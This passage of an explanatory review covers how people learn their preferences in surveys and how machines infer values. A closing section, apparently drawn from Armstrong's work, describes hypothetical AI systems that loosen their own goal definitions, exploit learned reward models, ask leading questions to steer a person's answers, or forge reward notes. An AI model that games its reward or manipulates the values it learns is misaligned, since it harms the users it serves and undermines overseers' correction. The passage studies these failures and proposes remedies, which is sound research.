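The last row isn't in the fourfold classification, and it matches the second row exactly. This may not matter much to a government that wants a usable figure, because the later answers are better either way. But it means that this kind of survey can't show whether anyone learned her own values.

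Repetition can also teach people to answer strategically. Scheufele and Bennett asked Sydney residents to make four choices between doing nothing, which was free, and preserving part of a coastal wilderness for between $50 and $300. As people went on, their choices became more accurate, but they also seemed more aware of how the order of the prices could work in their favour. Few behaved as though the lowest price they had seen must be available. The results fit better with people weighing the hope of a lower price against the risk that nobody would protect the land for so little, or just judging whether each offer was a good deal compared with earlier ones.

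### Less noise or a different value

Choice experiments give researchers another way to look for the two kinds of learning. In a common model, the chance that a person accepts an offer is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(w − c)))

where w is the most she would pay, c is the price, and μ measures how reliably her answers follow her valuation. If μ is close to zero, she is almost tossing a coin. Learning how the questions work should raise μ, while discovering a preference can change w.

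| | w | μ | Chance that she accepts a price of £20 | Price she accepts half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £30 | 0.05 | 62% | £30 |
| After she gets used to the questions | £30 | 0.20 | 88% | £30 |
| After she finds she cares less than she thought | £15 | 0.05 | 44% | £15 |

Carlsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to choices between chicken breast fillets. Their respondents made 16 choices, and the last eight repeated the first eight. Willingness to pay rose significantly for two of the four features, which looks like preference discovery. But answers to the first choice were much noisier than all the others, and the differences were no longer significant when the researchers left that choice out. They concluded that people had mostly been learning how to answer.

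The published version also reports that the effect of price on people's choices changed between the two halves. Researchers calculate willingness to pay for a feature by dividing the feature's weight by the weight of price. If people start giving price a fifth less weight, they will appear willing to pay a quarter more for every feature, even if their feelings about the chicken haven't changed. They may have discovered that spending bothers them less than they thought, or they may have stopped taking imaginary prices seriously.

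### Practice questions and advance disclosure

If the first answer is mostly noise, researchers could treat the first question as practice. Such a practice question is called an instructional choice set. With advance disclosure, researchers instead tell people about the coming choices before they make any, so that they can consider all the options when thinking about what they want.

In a survey on food safety, Abate, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018), *Inducing value and institutional learning effects in stated choice experiments*, gave one group a practice question, another advance disclosure, and a control group neither. They found some evidence that practice reduced people's uncertainty about the task, as intended. Both treatments also seemed able to remove a status quo bias that differed between men and women. If a few minutes' preparation can remove this bias, it probably wasn't a firm preference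 for existing food. It is less clear that either treatment helped people discover their tastes.

The effects of advance disclosure are hard to attribute to one kind of learning, because previewing the choices can help a respondent think about her values and also shows her how the survey works and which prices to wait for. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, studied choices about tap water and found that the order of the questions affected people's answers. Advance disclosure changed the pattern of these effects but didn't eliminate them, so order can't have mattered only because people didn't know what was coming.

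Practice questions carry their own risk, because respondents may take the options in them as a guide to what is normal. Meyerhoff and Glenk (2015), in *Learning how to choose*, tested this by giving groups practice questions with different costs and different improvements in water quality. The choice of practice question changed how much people were later willing to pay but produced no strong learning effects. They warn that such questions might therefore do "more harm than good", and recommend that researchers who use them anyway choose trade-offs that match what respondents already believe. That should reduce surprise but could also reinforce a mistaken belief about what things cost.

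Some surveys may not need to train respondents first. Jiang, Penn and Hu (2025), in *Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments*, compared real and hypothetical choices in three datasets and found no significant learning or fatigue in either. But researchers are still studying how the first price shown affects answers. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, varied that price in pairs of yes-or-no questions about health, a field in which they say this bias has received little attention.

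### Changing only the facts

None of these designs separates facts about the good from everything else a respondent might learn. Needham and colleagues separated the two in a survey about restoring wetlands on the Tay Estuary in Scotland to reduce flooding and provide wildlife habitat. They invited 4,000 households and got 593 usable responses.

Respondents first took a nine-question quiz on flooding and wetlands, then read three, six or nine facts, each answering one quiz question. The researchers chose the number at random, except that nobody saw fewer facts than their quiz score suggested they knew. The software first showed people the facts they already knew, so that any extra ones would be new. Everyone then read the same description of the project, ticked the amounts they would pay each year in extra council tax, from £0 to £150, and took the quiz again.

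| First quiz score | Facts shown | People | Average second score | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 151 | 3.5 | £45.17 |
| 1–3 | 6 | 78 | 4.5 | £51.47 |
| 1–3 | 9 | 72 | 4.9 | £42.01 |
| 4–6 | 6 | 97 | 5.4 | £37.99 |
| 4–6 | 9 | 94 | 6.3 | £47.66 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 12 | 8.2 | £45.00 |

Respondents learned only a little. On average, they saw about three new facts and could recall fewer than half of them a few minutes later. Among those who knew least, going from six facts to nine raised scores less than going from three to six. Most of the improvement came from people who had first answered "I don't know". Those who had guessed wrong tended to stay wrong, perhaps because nobody had told them their answers were incorrect.

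Learning the facts had no significant effect on the average offer or on how widely offers varied, except that people who knew little offered about £9 less when they saw nine facts than when they saw six. They had barely learned the extra three, and Needham and colleagues suggest that the added material may have made them feel uninformed. The effect was smaller and not significant among people who thought the survey might influence policy.

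The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Among the people who knew least, those who saw six facts offered £6.30 more than those who saw three. Individual offers varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from £7 less to £20 more.

The result also doesn't show that people had settled preferences. In the formula with two unknowns, learning a fact changes what an option is worth only if the fact bears on how much the person would get out of it. Everyone had already read how many homes the scheme would protect, so some of the extra facts may have added little. Other possible explanations, which Needham and colleagues offer, are that people had already looked up whatever mattered to them, that they fitted the new facts to what they already thought, or that their preferences take longer to change than the 10 to 25 minutes the survey lasted.

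The random assignment is valuable because knowledge and valuation are often correlated for reasons other than knowledge changing the valuation. Needham and colleagues found that people who started with more knowledge tended to offer less for the wetland. They also describe a survey by LaRiviere and colleagues on cold-water corals in Norway, in which people who scored above average on a quiz offered more. Neither pattern shows how teaching people would affect their offers, since, for example, people who already care about corals may have learned more about them.

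*What is the Causal Effect of Information and Learning* (Czajkowski, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the same experiment, drew a bolder conclusion. Among people who knew little at the start, those who learned the most offered to pay the least, which the researchers called "learning overload". But they couldn't rule out that all the groups had the same average valuation, and the idea doesn't appear in the published version.

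The earlier paper included a group of 79 people who saw all nine facts without taking the first quiz. They offered about £30 on average, and every group that took the quiz offered between £6 and £14 more. Only two of these differences were clearly significant, so the higher offers could be due to chance. But taking a quiz may make people feel that a subject is important, so measuring their knowledge could itself raise their offers.

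Facts can also change how people view the survey itself. *Information consequentiality and credibility in stated preference surveys* examines this possibility in a study of urban green space and climate adaptation. A respondent who reads about the policy behind a project may start to believe that her answer will count, and so answer more carefully or more strategically. She would then offer a different amount even though neither her tastes nor her beliefs about the green space had changed.

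### Learning without tasting

Surveys let researchers study unfamiliar things that people might really have to pay for, which experiments with induced values can't do. But unlike the invented fruits in the experiment by Delaney and colleagues, a wetland has no known value to check the answers against. If a woman's offer moves from £20 to £40 during a survey and stays there, the researchers can't tell whether it has moved towards her true value.

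A survey respondent also has to imagine how much she would value a proposed wetland, like a student who trades a mug without drinking from it. Researchers could adapt the tasting experiments by giving everyone the same facts about the wetland and then taking a randomly chosen half to visit a similar one nearby. The visitors might still learn new facts, such as how muddy the paths are, and a visit in dry weather would teach them very little about how much they would value flood protection.

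## Mathematical results on inferring the values of a person who errs and is still learning

Researchers can ask a woman in a survey what a wetland is worth to her, but a machine that serves her every day would often have to infer her values from what she does. The usual approach to this problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

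A person's behaviour never completely determines their reward function. If Ann picks tea over coffee, the drinks might be worth 2 and 1 to her, or 20 and 10. This ambiguity is harmless because she would choose the same way in either case. A more troublesome ambiguity arises if Ann walks to work through a park and this is also the shortest route. She may love the park or be in a hurry, and an observer could find out which only by watching her on other journeys.

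In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) credit Amin and Singh with separating these two ambiguities, and they add a third that arises because people make mistakes. This third ambiguity would remain even if the observer could watch Ann everywhere.

### One habit, three explanations

Suppose Ann takes tea from the office drinks machine every morning and never takes coffee.

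| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values most |
| She prefers coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values least |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless of its value |

All three explanations predict that she will take tea tomorrow. The second sounds absurd, but it fits her behaviour perfectly.

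Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point in general. They call Ann's full pattern of behaviour π, and split any explanation of it into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and includes all her biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. For any R, some planner fits, since a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. And if p and R fit, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then applies p, so the two minus signs cancel. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching Ann for longer wouldn't help.

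The ambiguity matters once a machine acts on its conclusion. If it starts buying Ann's drinks and always chooses tea when she prefers coffee, it will give her the worse drink every day. Choosing by coin toss would halve the worst-case loss, and no other strategy can reduce it further. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

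Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can run one on the other and get π. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
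2. A few more lines turn a description of π into an explanation. One says that Ann does π and values everything at zero. Another gives her a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must also describe her biases and how strong each one is.

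The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a sensible explanation would need. For example, it would have to account for why an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

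The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a program that picks the lowest-scoring option is about as short as one that picks the highest. The lengths might differ by a few symbols in some programming languages, but the choice of language is not evidence about Ann.

### What the observer has to assume

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and their conclusions often agree. If Ann grimaces at her coffee, her colleagues will conclude that she dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and say that no amount of observation could supply them.

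One of their own suggestions is to look at how a person reaches her decision. In their example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet, which could have two explanations. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence is a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we could see that she worked out her chances from the cards alone, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards, and that also requires assumptions.

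The most common assumption, noisy rationality, is that people usually choose what is better for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out the possibility that Ann always takes the drink she values least. The assumption works badly when people repeat the same mistake, because the observer then takes the mistake for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that instead infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. That should work as long as the biases the observer considers include the ones the person has.

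Other researchers ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, usually assuming that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total, but most people would prefer the second.

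Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available. They prove that unlimited choices made this way identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one. Choices based on total reward don't always do so. Suppose a robot in a maze receives the same reward every minute until it leaves. If the reward is −1, it should hurry out, and if it is +1, it should stay for ever. Any two ten-minute clips from inside the maze have equal totals in both cases, so choices based on totals don't reveal which reward the robot receives. If people choose by regret and the reward is −1, a clip of the robot heading for the exit beats a clip of it wandering about. If the reward is +1, the two clips tie, because a robot that is still inside has lost nothing by moving towards the exit.

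In their experiment, people compared clips from a simple grid world, and the regret model predicted the choices better than totals did. This is good evidence for the assumption in a task that people understand. But the model relies on people being able to recognise the best decisions when they see them, which is less plausible for tasks where they would want a machine's help.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Their method assumes that a person prefers the corrected movement to the one it replaced, and that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse before she intervened. Nobody can observe her true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values identified her goal in the task and predicted when she would intervene. These are useful tests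 of the method, but accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that the learned values were right, because a person with different values and different errors could behave in the same way.

### A walk to a closed café

Suppose Ann wants coffee and walks to the café at the end of her street on a Monday, thinking it is open. The café is closed on Mondays. An observer who knows this, and assumes that Ann does too, will conclude that she wants to visit a closed café. In terms of the formula with two unknowns, Ann has the wrong probabilities for the state of the world, but the observer explains her walk by attributing the wrong preferences to her.

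An observer using the regret model would make this mistake, because the model takes for granted that Ann knows which walks lead to coffee. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different model. They suppose that a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it and then adding V, the future reward she expects from the place where the clip ends:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + V(s_T)

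Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and s_T is the final situation. V can be completely wrong. In the simulated version, she picks the first of two clips with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first clip's score minus the second's.

Comparing Ann with Ben shows how this separates beliefs from values. Ben knows that the café is closed but enjoys looking at its window display. Both prefer ending up at the café door to ending up at the street corner by 1 point, Ann because she expects coffee and Ben because he expects to see more of the window. A minute at the door is in itself worth 0 points to Ann and 1 to Ben, while a minute of drinking coffee is worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Ben. In each comparison, the second clip shows a minute at the corner and ends there.

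| First clip | Chance that Ann picks it | Chance that Ben picks it |
|---|---|---|
| A minute at the corner, ending at the café door | 73% | 73% |
| A minute at the café door, ending at the corner | 50% | 73% |
| A minute drinking coffee, ending at the corner | 95% | 50% |

The first comparison can't distinguish them, just as the walk couldn't. In the other two, both clips end at the corner, so what Ann and Ben expect to happen next cancels out, and their choices depend only on what the minute itself was worth to them.

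Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it. If a reward function and V together fit her choices between clips, that reward function then matches her preferences over complete futures, even if she imagines those futures wrongly. The proof also requires her to expect that the effects of what happens in a clip won't last for ever, which is reasonable for a walk to a café but less so for anything irreversible.

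They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. The two people chose differently between clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. When the clips ended in different places, the method needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds a choice, a real person would need more than 40 hours. The method learned faster when both clips ended in the same place.

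This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. If Ann always favoured the clip with the lower score, the method would recover the opposite of her values. Marklund and Van Roy show how much an observer can infer by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

Their method handles mistakes about facts, but it assumes that Ann knows how much she values a minute of drinking coffee. If the clip showed a drink she had never tried, her choices would reveal only her guess about how much she would value it.

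### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a machine that helps a person who is still discovering her preferences. Suppose Mia has a film service with four genres. Every evening she asks for one, and the service plays a film from that genre or another. Mia finds out how much she enjoys the film, but the service sees only what she asked for and what it played. She is like a gambler trying to learn which slot machine pays best, except that the service chooses which machine to play.

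If Mia already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong genre by accident, the service could simply play the genre she had asked for most often. Its expected total loss would then stay below a fixed limit, however long she used it.

The same rule can fail badly if Mia is still learning. If her first few thrillers are bad, she may go back to comedies. Comedies then become her most frequent request, so the service plays nothing else, and she never finds out that she would have liked most thrillers better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases there is a real chance of getting stuck like this permanently. Each of Mia's mistakes affects what she learns next, so they don't average out as random slips would.

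The service can prevent this by playing each genre occasionally, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise playing the genre she requests most. As long as she most often requests the genre she has enjoyed most so far, the share of evenings with the wrong genre shrinks towards zero. In effect, the service imposes the kind of trial that Alice decided wasn't worthwhile when she passed up the mangosteen.

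Good learners are not necessarily the easiest people to help. Suppose each film is either good or bad, and Mia asks for the same genre after a good film and a different one after a bad film. Without help, she would keep doing poorly, because she abandons her favourite genre after every bad film. But her next request always shows whether she liked the last film, so the service can learn as well as if it had observed her enjoyment directly.

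Chan and colleagues simulated people who learned in several different ways and chose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the people's total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she knows her tastes and slips at random |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
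| Stays after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |

For three of these four people, a robot that ignored their learning was worse than no robot. Robots that assumed the wrong kind of learning sometimes did harm too, so it matters how people learn. The simulations can't show this, because they used simple rules in place of people.

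### What a change of behaviour reveals

A learner can sometimes reveal more about her values than someone who already knows all the facts. In an example from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), a person can do A, which usually produces an apple, or B, which usually produces a banana. Suppose instead that A and B are buttons that each give an apple half the time. Someone who knew this would have no reason to prefer either button, so her choices would reveal nothing about her taste in fruit.

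Suppose a learner presses button A, gets an apple and presses A again. She repeats a choice with probability 0.8 if she liked the result and 0.2 if she didn't. An observer who initially thought she was equally likely to prefer apples or bananas should now put the probability that she prefers apples at 0.8. Her second press is evidence of her preference because she wrongly believes that the button affects which fruit she gets.

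Giles and Chan found the same effect in some larger simulations, especially when people's choices were noisy. When choices were more reliable, a well-informed person sometimes revealed more. In one grid world with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner already knew the grid did barely better than chance, even after watching 181 attempts. Slight errors about how she learned reduced the observer's accuracy much less.

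Researchers often let people practise before they start recording. These results support doing so if the analysis ignores learning, but if it accounts for learning, leaving out the practice may lose useful evidence. In some of the simulations, the earliest attempts were the most informative because changes in behaviour were easier to trace to particular experiences.

### The viewer who settles on thrillers

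In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer could learn by watching someone like Mia without interfering. They motivate the problem with a film recommender whose user explores several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. The observer sees which films she watches, but not how much she enjoys them, and has to estimate her reward function every evening.

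Their first model of the learner says very little about how she learns. It assumes only that her average regret vanishes. If R(a) is what genre a is worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 1, her total regret after T evenings is

Regret(T) = Σₜ [R(best) − R(aₜ)] ≤ f(T)

where aₜ is what she watches on evening t and f(T)/T shrinks towards zero. She can keep making mistakes, as long as they cost her less and less per evening.

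In this case the observer can simply guess that Mia's favourite is whatever she watched last. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.6 and documentaries 0.2.

| Evening | Mia watches | Her loss | Observer's guess | Loss from following the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentary | 0.8 | Documentary | 0.8 |
| 2 | Comedy | 0.4 | Documentary | 0.8 |
| 3 | Thriller | 0 | Comedy | 0.4 |
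| 4 | Comedy | 0.4 | Thriller | 0 |
| 5 | Thriller | 0 | Comedy | 0.4 |
| 6 onwards | Thriller | 0 | Thriller | 0 |
| Total | | 1.6 | | 2.4 |

The observer incurs each of her losses one evening later and loses at most 1 on its arbitrary first guess, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) is √T, for instance, the total is at most 11 after 100 evenings and at most 101, or about 0.01 an evening, after 10,000. If her choices also depend on the situation, such as whether the children are watching, the observer can copy what she last did in the same situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

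This guarantee is easy to prove because most of it follows from the assumption that the person's average regret vanishes. A woman who never tries a genre she would have loved loses the same amount every evening, so her average regret doesn't vanish and the theorem doesn't cover her. The proofs also assume that a genre is worth the same to Mia every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to rewards that vary by chance, as they would if some thrillers were better than others.

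The observer may also learn very little about the rest of her tastes. Suppose another viewer watches thrillers from the first evening and never tries comedies. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or she may like both equally. Her behaviour is the same in either case, and her regret is zero, so the observer can't tell whether the gap between the genres is 1 or 0. Guessing 0.5 minimises the worst-case error, but the guess is still wrong by 0.5 every evening, or by 500 in total after 1,000 evenings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar pair of reward functions to prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how strongly such a learner prefers one option to another.

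A recommender that only has to pick a film she likes may not need to know how strong her preference is. It does need to know this when there is a trade-off, such as whether to pay for a thriller when a comedy is free.

Their second model makes a stronger assumption, and there the observer can recover the strengths. In the Boltzmann model, Mia picks genre a with a probability proportional to e^(βR̂(a)). R̂(a) is her current estimate of how much she likes the genre, and β measures how reliably she picks what she thinks is better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that her estimates converge on the truth quickly enough for her average error to vanish. The observer counts how often she has picked each genre so far, and turns the shares into differences in value:

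R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · ln(share of a / share of b)

Suppose β is 2, and Mia has the same tastes as before. For the first 30 films she has no idea what she likes and watches each genre equally often. After that, her estimates are correct. If she then picks each genre exactly as often as the model predicts, the observer's estimates develop like this:

| Films watched | Share that were thrillers | Estimated gap between thrillers and comedies | Estimated gap between thrillers and documentaries |
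|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 58% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| True values | 61% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Her uninformed choices stay in the average, but their share of it shrinks. With real choices there would also be sampling error. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every genre, and it is weaker if she rarely picks one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some other algorithm has a better guarantee for predicting how often a Boltzmann learner will pick each option.

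The averaging method works because this version of Mia never fully settles on thrillers. She still watches comedies 27% of the time, and the model treats each one as a mistake that indicates how close comedies come to thrillers in her preferences. If she watches them because she likes variety, the model's estimate of her values will be wrong. The observer would also lose this evidence if she stopped making mistakes.

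The observer also has to know β. If β were 4 instead of 2, the same choices would imply that every gap was half as large. A negative β would reverse the inferred preferences, which is the mirror-image problem again. The model assumes that β is not negative.

### Learning about the films or about herself

Mia's changing choices could mean that she is discovering her preferences or that she is learning facts about the service. Suppose she finds that its comedies are worth only 0.2 to her. She may dislike comedies, or she may love good ones and have found that the service has hardly any. Her requests would be the same in both cases, and so would any estimate based on them. If the service then bought some excellent comedies, recommending them to her would be a mistake if she dislikes comedies but a great success if she loves good ones.

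The results differ in which kinds of learning or error they allow.

| Result | Factual learning or mistaken beliefs | Preference discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Any mistake is possible, but the person isn't learning | Not included |
| Marklund and Van Roy | Covers mistaken beliefs about what will happen next | Assumes she knows what each moment is worth to her |
| Chan and colleagues | She already knows what each choice leads to, but may be learning how good the options are | Included, but not separated from learning how good the options are |
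| Giles and Chan | Included | Included, but not separated from factual learning |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Included | Included, but not separated from factual learning |

Giles and Chan describe the assistive bandit as a model of learning about reward only. This is true in the sense that Mia knows she will get a comedy when the service plays one. But the mathematics would be the same for a gambler learning facts about slot machines. In their simulations, the learner keeps a single number for each action in each situation, which combines what the action leads to with how much she likes it. So the woman who pressed A again might have just discovered that she likes apples, or might have known it all along and been learning what the button does. The 2026 theorems likewise require only that the learner's regret or errors shrink, for whatever reason.

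Marklund and Van Roy's model suggests a way to separate the two. An observer could show Mia pairs of clips that end in the same place and ask her to compare them in January and again in June. If she had learned only facts about what usually happens next, her choices should stay the same on average. If they changed, either her tastes or her view of them would probably have changed. The clips would have to show everything about a film that matters to her, because otherwise she could still be learning facts about what was in them.

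## AI systems that can change the values they are learning

A machine that talks to Mia and acts on her behalf can change her tastes as well as misread them, while an observer who only watches her choose films can't change them. If the machine's designers score it by how well it satisfies the values it has learned, it may score higher by learning values that are easy to satisfy, or by changing hers.

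### A loose definition of a chocolate bar

Stuart Armstrong explained the basic problem in an online post called *Learning values versus learning knowledge*. A machine that dealt with people would probably learn what they mean by "chocolate bar", even though the term is extremely hard to define precisely. If Ann asks it to find a shop that sells chocolate bars, an accurate concept can only help.

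Now suppose its programmers tell the machine to make chocolate bars, give it an incomplete definition and leave it to learn the rest. Its success now depends on the definition it settles on, so it would do best with one that is easy to meet, such as Armstrong's "any collection of more than one atom". It would still need the accurate concept for other purposes, so it would store that under another name. The machine would then have an accurate concept of what Ann means by a chocolate bar but make something else, much as the grocer's program inferred her dislike of a fruit and hid it in a smoothie. Armstrong compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

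Commenters replied that he had built the failure into his example. People manage with incomplete definitions all the time without exploiting every gap. A sensible designer would connect the machine's goals to the knowledge it keeps updating, so that whatever it learned about chocolate bars would also improve its goal. One commenter said that the machine's design would have to allow doublethink for it to misunderstand chocolate in its goals but nowhere else. Another suggested telling it to make whatever most people would understand to be a chocolate bar.

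Armstrong answered that connecting goals to knowledge isn't enough, because the designers must also ensure that the labels in the goal come to mean what they intended. They have to write the goal before the machine understands language. Even if the machine understood every instruction from the start, the designers would still have to program it to follow them. Telling it to make what most people would call a chocolate bar only replaces one phrase in ordinary language with another. He added that filling the gaps in a concept is partly creative, since someone has to decide how the concept applies to new cases.

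The commenters were right that nothing forces a machine to loosen its own goal. If its score depends on chocolate bars as people understand them, a looser definition would not raise that score. But the separation they considered unnatural is now common. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward to train an assistant. The assistant may know a lot about people, but its training rewards whatever the preference model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that if developers optimise too hard against a learned reward, its scores stop tracking what they were supposed to measure.

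In that case the assistant exploits errors in a fixed definition. Armstrong's worry goes further, because his machine is still learning the definition while it acts.

### Leading questions

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) expresses this worry mathematically. It calls a learning process riggable if the machine's own actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns.

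Suppose a machine is booking a holiday for Ann, who is equally likely to want a beach holiday or a walking holiday. Beach holidays are easier to arrange well. The machine scores 10 points if she wants the beach and gets it, 2 if she wants to walk and gets that, and 0 if it books the wrong one. It can ask her a neutral question, which she will answer correctly, or a leading question, which she will always answer with "beach".

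| Question | Score if her answer defines what she wants | Score if her answer is evidence of what she already wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 |
| Leading | 10 | ½ × 10 = 5 |

The machine does better by asking the leading question only if her answer defines the target. If her answer is just evidence of what she wants, the machine learns nothing from it, because she would have said "beach" whatever she wanted. The machine still assigns even odds, so its best choice is the beach, which is worth 5.

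The same contrast appears if the question is only slightly leading. Let q be the probability that the question leads Ann to answer "beach" when she would rather walk. The expected score is 6 + 4q if her answer defines the target, and 6 − q if her answer is evidence about the target. Any amount of pressure therefore raises the expected score in the first design and lowers it in the second.

Treating the answer as evidence is the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues favour. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the machine can't affect, so that the machine is just finding out those facts:

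P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history)

Here R is a reward function, μ is one way the world might be, and the history is everything the machine has done and observed. The machine's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but they can't change μ itself.

Every riggable learning process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes aren't riggable. The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks tells it. Rewards come more easily to bankers. If the parents are sure to agree, the child gets the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't improve its odds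 of hearing "banker", so the process isn't riggable. It is still influenceable, because the answer can depend on which parent the child asks.

Ruling out rigging alone wouldn't be enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, and the same goes for black, so nothing is rigged on average. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the machine will make the switch and then lose deliberately.

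A riggable process can even lead a machine to accept a loss by every standard it might learn, in order to choose which one it learns. Suppose becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1, and that the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up in. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 as a banker that way and would get only 1 as a doctor by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads a machine to accept such a loss, and that every riggable process would do so under some relabelling of its rewards.

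Their remedy can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose the designers tell a machine to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note an hour from now. The machine could write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that the person would have written had the machine never been switched on, forging the note would gain it nothing, because a forged note wouldn't show what the person would have written.

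They tested this in a small grid world with money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One machine gave each career half weight until it asked a parent. It then adopted the answer of whichever parent it had asked first. The other machine used the remedy, with the correct career defined as the one the mother would name if asked.

| What the parents would say | First machine, by its own score | First machine, by the mother's answer | Machine with the remedy |
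|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the first machine could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and took the money. In the third row, it asked the father because he stood closer.

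The remedy requires a fact for the machine to find out. If Ann had no preference between the beach and walking until someone asked her, as preference construction implies, her answer to the neutral question isn't evidence of what she already wanted. The designers could instead treat what she would have said to a neutral question as the fact. But if two questions both seem neutral and would have drawn different answers, the designers' choice between them determines what the machine treats as her value. In the grid world, the mother was right only because the researchers had made asking her the default.

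Armstrong and colleagues also say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. But being able to correct a machine as it learns is one of the main reasons to have it learn from people. To avoid rigging, designers would have to give up some of that ability or settle a great deal in advance.

### Which of a person's changing values should count

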